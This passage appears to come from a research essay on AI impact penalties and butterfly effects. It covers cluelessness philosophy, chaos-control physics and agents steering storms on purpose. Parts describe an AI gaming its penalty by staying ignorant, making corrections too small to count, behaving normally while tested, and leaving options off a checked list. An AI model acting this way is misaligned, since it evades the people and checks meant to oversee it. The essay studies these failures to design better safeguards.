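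MacAskill and Mogensen reject the outcome test because it permits reckless endangerment. They also reject a fixed probability below which effects don't count. Suppose this cut-off is one in 10,000, and someone is about to press a button that brings a modest benefit but has a chance of killing one person that is slightly below the cut-off. Just before pressing it, they learn that the button could kill a million people instead of one, with the same probability. The expected number of deaths rises from about 0.0001 to about 100, but the risk is still below the cut-off. The probability below which someone may ignore a risk must therefore depend on how bad the outcome would be.

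In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves uses "foreseeable" in a similarly broad sense. An outcome can be foreseeable in this sense even if it is very unlikely whatever the agent does, as long as there is clear reason to think the agent's choice changes its probability. A penalty based on this test, the odds test, penalizes changes in the probabilities of outcomes.

The odds test also misses dangers the agent hasn't looked for, because the agent predicts no change in their odds. The table shows which effects would count in four cases.

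| Case | Outcome test | Odds test | Observer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known poison, unknown victims | No | Yes | Yes |
| Toxic solvent with a warning the agent hasn't read | No | No | Yes |
| New compound that only the agent knows is toxic | No | Yes | No |
| Sneeze that eventually moves a hurricane | No | No | No |

A designer could count an effect if it meets either the odds test or the observer test, which would cover both the solvent and the new compound. The odds test alone gives the agent a reason to stay ignorant, because a robot can avoid the penalty by not reading the warning. The observer test removes that incentive for dangers that people already understand, but not for dangers that only an AI could discover.

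Arbital objects more generally that this repair seems to confuse the agent's model of the world with the world itself. The poison does the same damage whatever the agent knows about it, but the penalty changes with the agent's knowledge.

### Cluelessness

Philosophers have debated the same rule for human beings. James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) argues against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) set out the argument. Many of the most important acts change who is born, so their foreseeable consequences are a tiny part of the total. If rightness depends on the total, hardly anybody can tell whether such an act was right. This would be true even of Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust, which changed who was born on an enormous scale.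 But that decision was plainly wrong, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

Lenman's own view resembles the habit Krakovna described and is a version of the observer test. According to MacAskill and Mogensen, he holds that effects even an ideally conscientious person couldn't foresee generally don't affect whether an act is permissible.

Greaves takes consequences into account and asks whether the unforeseeable ones make a difference. One old answer is that they don't, because effects die away like ripples on a pond. Greaves rejects this because a child who would not otherwise have existed affects the world as much as anybody else does. Another answer is that the good and bad effects cancel, but in any actual history they probably don't. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be good or bad by one unit, the total will on average be about 80 units from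 zero, which is far larger than a foreseeable benefit of one unit.

What does cancel is the expected value. Suppose a pedestrian can help an old lady across the road or walk on, and that two distant futures are worth V₁ and V₂. Helping might lead to the first future and walking on to the second, or the other way round. If the pedestrian gives each of these possibilities the same probability p, together they add

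p(V₁ − V₂) + p(V₂ − V₁) = 0

to the expected advantage of helping. Only the foreseeable effects are left to decide the matter. This is a better reason for leaving out butterfly effects than the observation that people usually ignore them.

The cancellation isn't perfect, however. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, points out that helping the old lady does change some odds, such as the chance of befriending her or falling in love with her son. Friederich therefore requires only that we have no reason to expect the unforeseeable effects of one choice to be substantially better than those of the other. That is enough for a pedestrian who cares whether effects are good or bad. But an impact penalty usually counts good and bad changes alike, so a robot that helped the old lady could be penalized for the possible friendship.

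Greaves's argument also needs some form of the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects this principle. A standard objection is that the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. The chance that an unknown book has a red cover is a half if the options are "red" and "not red", but a tenth if they are ten colours. Greaves replies that this defeats only an unrestricted version of the principle. For every story in which moving a hand causes a hurricane, there is an equally plausible one in which keeping the hand still causes it.

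*Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that the principle has no independent defence, but argues that all practical reasoning depends on it. *Clues for Consequentialists* makes a statistical argument that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, which is a reason to follow them even though we know very little about their distant effects.

### When the unforeseeable effects don't cancel

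Some long-term effects have no such mirror image. Distributing bednets saves children from malaria, which probably affects population size. There are reasonable arguments that a larger population would do harm and that it would do good, but no agreed way to weigh them. Greaves calls this *complex cluelessness* and calls the hurricane kind *simple cluelessness*. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

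*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) represents this kind of doubt with a range of probabilities. In its example, a donor can pay for bednets, which bring one child 10 units of benefit, or grant a sick child's wish, which brings 1 unit. Future generations lose 100 units if humanity depletes its resources and gain 50 if it doesn't. The chance of depletion is 30% if the donor grants the wish, but could be anywhere from 30% to 80% if the donor buys bednets. Granting the wish then has an expected value of 6, while that of the bednets is somewhere between −60 and 15, so neither choice is clearly better.

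A penalty on changed odds has the same difficulty. The bednets change the chance of depletion by somewhere between 0 and 0.5, so the penalty is between 0 and β/2. Using the lowest figure could leave a disaster with too small a penalty, while using the highest could bring back paralysis, because people can find a serious argument that almost any large project will go wrong.

Kollin and colleagues suggest setting aside the people for whom the comparison is unclear, in this case future generations, and deciding based on everybody else. The bednets are then better by 10 units to 1. They discuss two versions of this rule, both with drawbacks. One can violate the principle that an option is better if it does better however things turn out. Both can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, although Kollin and colleagues argue that a suitable rule for sequences of choices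 prevents anyone from exploiting this. Ignoring future generations because they are hard to predict seems a dangerous default for a powerful AI.

### Replies to the paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen's paralysis argument starts from a strict rule against causing harm and concludes that everybody should stay at home. Lenman's view suggests an apparently simple way to avoid this conclusion by ignoring harm that nobody could have foreseen. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that no suitable definition of "foreseeable" avoids it. The cut-off fails in the button case, and a test that weighs probability against badness is already part of their argument.

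The paralysis comes from counting harms that an agent causes more heavily than harms it allows. Suppose a stranger has the same probability q of dying young many years from now whether a driver goes out or stays at home. If a death that the driver causes counts twice as much as one that the driver merely allows, going out scores −2q and staying at home scores −q, even though the stranger's risk is the same. A penalty on changes in this probability is q − q = 0, so it doesn't keep the driver at home.

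MacAskill and Mogensen consider a defence along these lines, that the trip is justifiable because it leaves nobody with worse prospects. They respond with the example of an ambulance whose onboard computer will run over a pedestrian when that is the only way to save a larger number of patients. Everybody in the town may be safer on average with this ambulance, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be impermissible for the town to use it.

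Whether an odds test penalizes the ambulance depends on when the forecast is made. On the day the town buys it, nobody's chance of survival falls, so a penalty on losses is zero. Once somebody is standing in the road, the computer's decision to keep going lowers that person's chance of survival from nearly 1 to nearly 0. To make the penalty cover this death, a designer has to compare forecasts at each action, which brings back the problem of the open door.

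Another reply to the paralysis argument is that the original agent isn't responsible for harm that comes about through somebody else's free choice. That would excuse the person in Turner's example who persuades somebody else to light the fire. MacAskill and Mogensen object with the case of an arms trader who can sell weapons to a brutal dictator. They think the trader should refuse, even though the dictator will then buy the same weapons elsewhere.

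The odds test also has trouble with this case, because the victims' chances are the same whether or not the trader sells, so the penalty is zero. Excusing whatever people choose to do would be worse. Turner noted that an agent could then avoid penalties by getting people to do what it would be penalized for doing itself. But penalizing the agent for everything people do gives it a reason to restrict their freedom. Turner found no simple formula that separates manipulation from ordinary influence.

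### Sensitive causes

Friederich's approach depends less on what the agent knows. It distinguishes *insensitive* causes, which would have the same effect under many different conditions, from *sensitive* ones, which have their effect only if many other facts hold. Pressing a light switch turns on the lamp whatever the weather and whoever is in the room. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to the birth of a particular child, Max, but only if countless other people move exactly as they do. Calling the help "the" cause of Max's existence is arbitrary, and Friederich argues that holding people responsible for such effects would make responsibility meaningless.

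The distinction handles the poison case well. Small changes in the wind may determine who dies, but about 100 people die in any case, so the release is an insensitive cause of the total. The distinction is also a natural way to separate lighting a forest fire from disturbing the air. Friederich suggests in a note that it might weaken the paralysis argument, but doesn't develop the idea.

MacAskill and Mogensen give an example that may seem to count against this. An illusionist's box contains millions of hidden mechanisms, and pressing a button on top causes an audience member's death. Whoever presses the button has killed that person, however complicated the mechanism. But if the box works reliably, it is an insensitive cause despite its complexity.

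Friederich acknowledges that the distinction has no sharp boundary. It would also be unwise to excuse every sensitive effect, including those the agent predicted. Someone who knew exactly which movement of the air would start the forest fire, and made that movement, would be hard to excuse just because the fire also depended on many other things.

### Measuring impact with a weaker model

The technical version of this fix limits the model that predicts the agent's effects. Krakovna thought the easiest way to deal with butterfly effects might be to restrict the agent's ability to predict what its actions do, but noted that this would also make the agent less useful. A designer could try to keep the agent useful by giving it a detailed model for planning and a weaker one for calculating the penalty.

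Suppose the weaker model tracks furniture, people and their positions but leaves out the air. Like the crude model of an agent in training, it predicts a difference only if the robot breaks the vase. Butterfly effects can't affect the calculation because the model contains nothing that would transmit them.

Suppose a robot can clean a bathroom with soap for 9 points, or mix two cleaning products for 10 points and release a toxic gas. The weaker model includes the people in the house but has no link between the gas and their health, so it predicts that they will be fine. Both cleaning methods therefore get a penalty of zero, and the robot mixes the products at every value of β. If the planning model does include the gas's effect on health, the robot predicts the harm but still has no reason to avoid it.

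Making the weaker model imprecise may be better than making it blind. In the toy world with one weather number, suppose the model specifies that number only to within a band one thousandth wide, with every value in the band equally likely. A nudge of a millionth shifts the band by a thousandth of its width, so D, the total difference in probability, is 0.001. The weather then doubles both the original and shifted bands, but this can't increase D, because applying the same rule to two sets of possibilities never makes them easier to tell apart. Breaking the vase still gives a D of 1.

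With 1,000 weather numbers, the separate values of D could add up to 1, the same as for the vase, until mixing removes the difference. Making the bands ten times wider reduces this total to 0.1. But wider bands reduce D for small harms as well as for butterfly effects. If the model predicts the concentration of a gas only to within a band of 100 units, a leak that adds 1 unit has a D of 0.01, even if people who breathe it for years become ill. The designer could use wide bands for the weather and narrow ones for gases, but would first have to know which gases matter.

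Keeping the weaker model fixed would prevent the penalty from changing as the agent gets better at predicting. But the agent may also learn to do new things that the old model doesn't represent.

Arbital suggests a less ambitious use for an impact measure, showing people the largest effects of a plan so that they can decide whether to allow them. The measure still has to find those effects, but nobody has to choose a value of β that makes the agent both useful and safe.

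### Tools that declare their effects

Recent work on language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as email and calendars, often relies on a list of known effects. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels each tool according to whether it only calculates something, reads data, makes a change that can be corrected later, or does something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the sender can't make people forget what they have read.

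The agent must ask the user before any irreversible action, read data before changing it, and avoid repeating actions such as payments. A program replays the agent's calls and checks them against these rules, so it doesn't need to simulate what would have happened otherwise.

This amounts to an observer test that someone carries out in advance, when writing the labels. The labels leave out butterfly effects, such as which children will be born because an email's recipient left home a minute later. But a message with the wrong dose of a medicine gets the same label as a birthday greeting, and the user has to notice the difference. Kovalenko and Redchych also cite a survey of 98,291 tools in which such labels were common but too coarse to show what a call would do.

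Training helped agents follow the rules for familiar tools, but this carried over only partly to new ones. Agents that had never seen the labels learned to ask for permission based on the names of particular tools, and often failed to ask when an unfamiliar tool did something equally irreversible.

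## Agents that could steer chaos on purpose

The repairs so far are designed for accidental butterfly effects. Krakovna pointed out in 2019 that an AI system, unlike a person, might cause them on purpose, and would not be penalized for it if the penalty ignored them. An agent steers chaos when it chooses a small action because chaotic growth will turn it into a particular large outcome.

In the Chaotic Hurricanes case from Filan's *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*, an AI can make a data centre easier to cool by sending hurricanes over industrial countries. Normal cooling also moves hurricanes around, but the resulting hurricanes hit empty land. Filan wants the AI to cool the data centre normally, so the penalty has to be low for accidental hurricanes and high for aimed ones.

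### Ten regions and one storm

Suppose one storm will form next month and strike one of ten regions. The AI can do nothing, cool the building normally, or steer the storm to region 5, which has most of the factories. The rewards are 0, 10 and 12, as in the ice-age case, and the penalty is β times D, the total difference in probability from doing nothing.

If nobody can forecast the storm, each region has a 0.1 chance of a hit whether the agent does nothing or runs the cooling normally. Steering raises the chance to nearly 1 for region 5 and lowers it to nearly 0 for the other nine, so D is about ½ × (0.9 + 9 × 0.1) = 0.9. The result depends on the model the designer uses to calculate the penalty.

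| Model used for the penalty | D, normal cooling | D, steering | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's own, which predicts the storm only if the AI steers it | 0 | 0.9 | Cools normally if β is above about 2.2 |
| A cruder one, which leaves out the effect of steering | 0 | 0 | Steers at every β |
| A perfect one | 1 | 1 | Steers if β is below 12, otherwise does nothing |

The cruder model, which is the weaker world model from the previous section, leaves out accidental butterfly effects and therefore deliberate ones too. The perfect model might predict that the storm will hit region 2 if the AI does nothing, region 7 if it cools normally and region 5 if it steers. It predicts each outcome with certainty, so normal cooling looks like as large a change as steering.

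Most agents would fall between the first row and the last. Suppose the AI's forecast gives one region a probability of q and divides the rest equally among the other nine. If normal cooling shifts the forecast to a different region, its D is q − (1 − q)/9. Steering the storm to a third region has a D of 1 − (1 − q)/9. The difference is 1 − q, which shrinks as forecasts improve. With these rewards, no value of β makes the AI cool normally when q is above about 0.84.

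### Controlling chaos with short forecasts

In the first row, the AI aims a storm whose path it couldn't have forecast. Physicists have done something similar with small chaotic systems since the early 1990s, making corrections so often that they only need to forecast a short way ahead.

A chaotic system contains many patterns of motion that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. These patterns are unstable, like a pencil standing on its point, so the system passes close to one and soon wanders off. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to keep the system near a chosen pattern. An experimenter waits until the system comes near the pattern, measures how far off it is, and slightly adjusts one setting, such as a voltage. The adjustment puts the system on a path that leads back to the pattern, and the experimenter measures and corrects again on each pass.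 The experimenter doesn't need the system's equations, because past measurements show how it behaves near the pattern.

The weather number in the toy world has such a pattern. If w is exactly 1/3, doubling takes it to 2/3 and then back to 1/3. A deviation x from this pattern becomes 2x at the next step. Suppose that the agent can now add a nudge u of up to a thousandth in either direction, so that

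xₙ₊₁ = 2xₙ + u

Choosing u = −2xₙ returns the weather number to the pattern if the deviation is at most 0.0005. It comes that close to 1/3 or 2/3 about once in 500 steps, so the agent only has to wait.

The agent never predicts more than one step ahead, but it has to keep measuring. If each measurement can be off by m, a nudge leaves a deviation of up to 2m, and the next nudge may have to be as large as 6m. The agent therefore keeps control if m is below a sixth of the largest nudge it can make. With an error of a millionth, nudges of six millionths are enough to keep the weather in the pattern. If the agent stops nudging, the weather leaves the pattern within about 18 steps.

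Smaller nudges mean a longer wait. For the system that Ott and colleagues simulated, their formula gives an average wait about 15 times longer if the largest allowed nudge is ten times smaller. If a random disturbance is too large for the next nudge to correct, the system breaks away and wanders until it happens to come back.

*Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990) shortened the wait by using chaotic growth. In the toy world, nudges of up to a thousandth in either direction cover a range of 0.002. After nine doublings this range covers the whole circle, so one well-chosen nudge can bring the weather number to any value in nine steps. *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992) cut the time needed to reach a target in one system from about ten billion units to about ten. *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories*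 (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) reported the first experiment to do this with a physical system.

*The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) explains that without chaos, an experimenter would need a push about as large as the change they want. The paper lists successful experiments in controlling chaos in lasers, chemical reactions and a rabbit's heart. According to daviddarling.info, an online science encyclopedia, NASA also used chaos control on the Genesis spacecraft, which had too little fuel to return directly to Earth.

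Small nudges can also decide between two permanent outcomes. Boccaletti and colleagues describe a simulated system that ends in one of two states, with a tangled boundary between the starting points that lead to each. A nudge of size ε can change the outcome for roughly a share ε^0.2 of the starting points. For ε = 0.01 this is about 40%, compared with 1% if the boundary were smooth. Nudges of that size raised the share of starting points that reached the preferred state from 50% to about 70%. This fits the estimate, since about half of the 40% would have reached that state without a nudge.

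### The precision that steering requires

These systems have only a few variables. In 2000, Boccaletti and colleagues still called it an open question how to control patterns in systems that extend through space, as the atmosphere does.

Aiming a storm with a single nudge is especially hard because the agent can't correct its mistakes. The effect of the nudge and the errors in the agent's measurements grow at the same rate. When the effect is large enough to move the storm to any of the ten regions, the errors must still be small enough for the agent to tell one region from the next, so they must start out about ten times smaller than the nudge. An agent that steers with the exhaust of a cooling fan would have to know the state of the rest of the atmosphere to within a tenth of the disturbance the exhaust causes.

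AI Impacts applies this limit to a story in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice, setting off a chain of events that ends with factories building machines to kill everybody. It calls such a plan ridiculous, because chaos would make some link in the chain unpredictable for any intelligence. That seems right for an AI that speaks once and then has to wait. The argument is less reassuring for an AI that can watch what happens and speak again, and AI Impacts also notes that controlling the weather would mean adjusting the inputs every day.

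### Steering a simulated cyclone

People have tried to weaken hurricanes since 1961, when an aircraft dropped silver iodide into Hurricane Esther. The American research programme that followed, Project Stormfury, never established that this works, as Sawada, Minamide and colleagues recount in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025). They also criticise many later simulation studies for comparing a storm with and without an intervention as if forecasters could predict both perfectly.

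In their own experiment, one simulated cyclone stood in for the real one. The controller estimated that cyclone's state from noisy measurements, using 100 simulations of its own. Every hour for 72 hours, it forecast one hour ahead and calculated where drying the air near the sea surface would weaken the storm most. The goal was to raise the pressure at the centre from about 955 to 960 hectopascals. The controller weakened the storm in every version of the experiment except the one that restricted the drying to the fewest places. The most useful places to dry the air were about 250 kilometres from the centre and moved around it as the storm developed.

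The controller needed hourly measurements of wind, temperature and humidity at about a million points, on a grid with points 10 kilometres apart horizontally and 25 vertical levels. It also used the same model that generated the "real" storm, an advantage nobody has with the actual atmosphere.

The interventions were small only in comparison with a cyclone. Sawada and colleagues estimate that each could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with about 100,000 for earlier proposals to cool the ocean. But the controller dried the lowest 500 metres of air by about half a gram of water per kilogram. Over 1,000 square kilometres, that amounts to nearly 300,000 tonnes of water vapour. An AI in a data centre could hardly remove that much unnoticed. The experiment also only weakened a storm and did not steer it. Sawada and colleagues say they did not set out to show that cyclones are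 controllable.

Research on weather control continues, partly through Japan's Moonshot programme, which explores ways to make heavy rain less intense by 2050. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) looks for useful interventions by changing the inputs of AI weather models, because physics-based models are too slow for many trials. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) proposes "Weather Jiu-Jitsu", which would redirect dangerous weather with small, well-timed pushes. The pushes worked in a version of Lorenz's simple model, but that model leaves out the physical processes needed to apply them.

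AI models make it much easier to search for effective changes. They can calculate how each starting value affects a later forecast, and *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) uses this to find the starting changes that most alter a cyclone forecast. The method filters out changes smaller than about 200 kilometres, so we can learn little from it about fans. Each search by Vonich and Hakim for better starting conditions took only about four hours on one graphics processor. But a change found with one model may have much less effect in another, as theirs did, and would presumably lose effect similarly in the real atmosphere.

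Aiming a hurricane at a chosen country therefore looks far beyond anything researchers have demonstrated. Smaller chaotic systems are more realistic targets, especially if an agent can measure them well and act on them repeatedly.

### Many small corrections

A steering agent may make many corrections that each barely change the forecast. Penalizing each correction separately can still add up to a penalty for the full effect. Let p be the probability that the storm hits region 5 if the agent stops acting now. Under successful steering, p rises from 0.1 to 1. New weather data also changes p, but by zero on average, because a good forecast already includes every change the forecaster expects. On average, the corrections must therefore account for the whole rise of 0.9. Ninety corrections that each raise p by 0.01 get a total penalty of 0.9β.

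This works only if the penalty uses forecasts as good as the agent's and counts very small shifts. If the designer ignores shifts below 0.02, perhaps because estimation errors are about that large, the agent can make all ninety corrections without penalty.

### Limiting what the agent can measure

Giving the agent a poor model of the world would prevent steering but, as usual, would make the agent less useful. A narrower restriction is possible because steering requires both precise measurements and repeated corrections, so the designer could withhold either one. A data-centre AI needs the local forecast and the temperature of its servers, but not a million readings an hour from the upper air, so withholding those readings would barely affect its work. The same restriction would not be practical for an AI whose job is to weaken cyclones, because that AI needs the readings.

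Human affairs are harder to protect in this way. An AI that talks with millions of people learns about public opinion as part of its ordinary work, and it can use each new conversation to correct its course. AI Impacts argues that chaos limits such influence, because even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second where the brain behaves chaotically. But AI Impacts also allows that statistical predictions might remain possible, and those may be enough for an agent that corrects itself often.

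### Detecting what the agent is optimising for

In 2019, Filan was most hopeful about methods that examine an AI's inner workings to find out whether it is deliberately optimising for some part of the world it shouldn't care about. This is how the aimed hurricane differs from the accidental one, since only the steering AI chooses its fan settings because of where the storm will go.

A behavioural test might reveal some of this steering. Suppose engineers run the AI on a simulated planet and change the winds over a distant ocean. An AI that is only cooling a building should respond to the heat outside and perhaps to the local forecast, but it has no reason to adjust its fans because of those winds. A steering AI has to adjust them, because its corrections depend on the winds. However, an AI that recognises the simulation could behave normally until the test ends, so engineers would also want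 to inspect how it makes decisions.

Filan thought that such an inspection might first require a better understanding of optimisation and philosophical progress on what it means for something inside a mind to refer to something outside it. In practice, an engineer who finds a part of the AI that tracks hurricanes also has to work out whether the AI is using it to steer them, avoid them or prepare for them.

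### Comparing the choice with a random one

Another possibility is to compare the agent's action with a random choice among similar actions, instead of with doing nothing. Arbital discusses a similar idea using the example of an AI that paints cars pink. Most ways of painting a car let people see that it is pink, while only a few involve paint that copies itself and spreads. A penalty might apply only to consequences that are unusual among the ways of doing the task.

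Suppose that 1,000 fan schedules cool the data centre equally well, and that each of ten regions gets the storm under 100 of them. Choosing a schedule at random then gives every region a 1/10 chance of the storm, even for an agent that can predict everything. But such an agent knows which region each schedule sends the storm to, so D between any schedule and the random choice is 0.9. The penalty is still the same whether the agent chooses a schedule innocently or to aim the storm.

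The difference appears only over many choices. If an AI picks schedules for their low electricity use, about one storm in ten will hit region 5, compared with nearly every storm if the AI is steering. Three hits in a row would happen by chance only once in a thousand times, but a single hit happens by chance one time in ten, so an AI that needs only one hurricane could escape notice.

The designer could instead have the AI list the schedules that cool the building well enough, and have a random generator pick one. Someone would have to check the list, because the AI could leave out every schedule that doesn't lead to region 5.

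A simpler version adds random variation to the fan speed after the AI has set it. In the toy world, random nudges larger than half the agent's biggest nudge can push the weather too far from the pattern for the next correction to bring it back. Small variations in fan speed would hardly affect the cooling, but they would no longer prevent the AI from steering the weather if it found a stronger way to disturb the air.

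Arbital also raises a problem with using typical consequences as the standard. If an AI shuts down a nuclear plant, people want it to prevent a release of radioactivity, even if a typical shutdown would release some. Similarly, if the AI knows which fan schedule would keep the hurricane away from a city in region 5, people would want it to use that schedule, because choosing at random leaves the city a one-in-ten chance of a direct hit.
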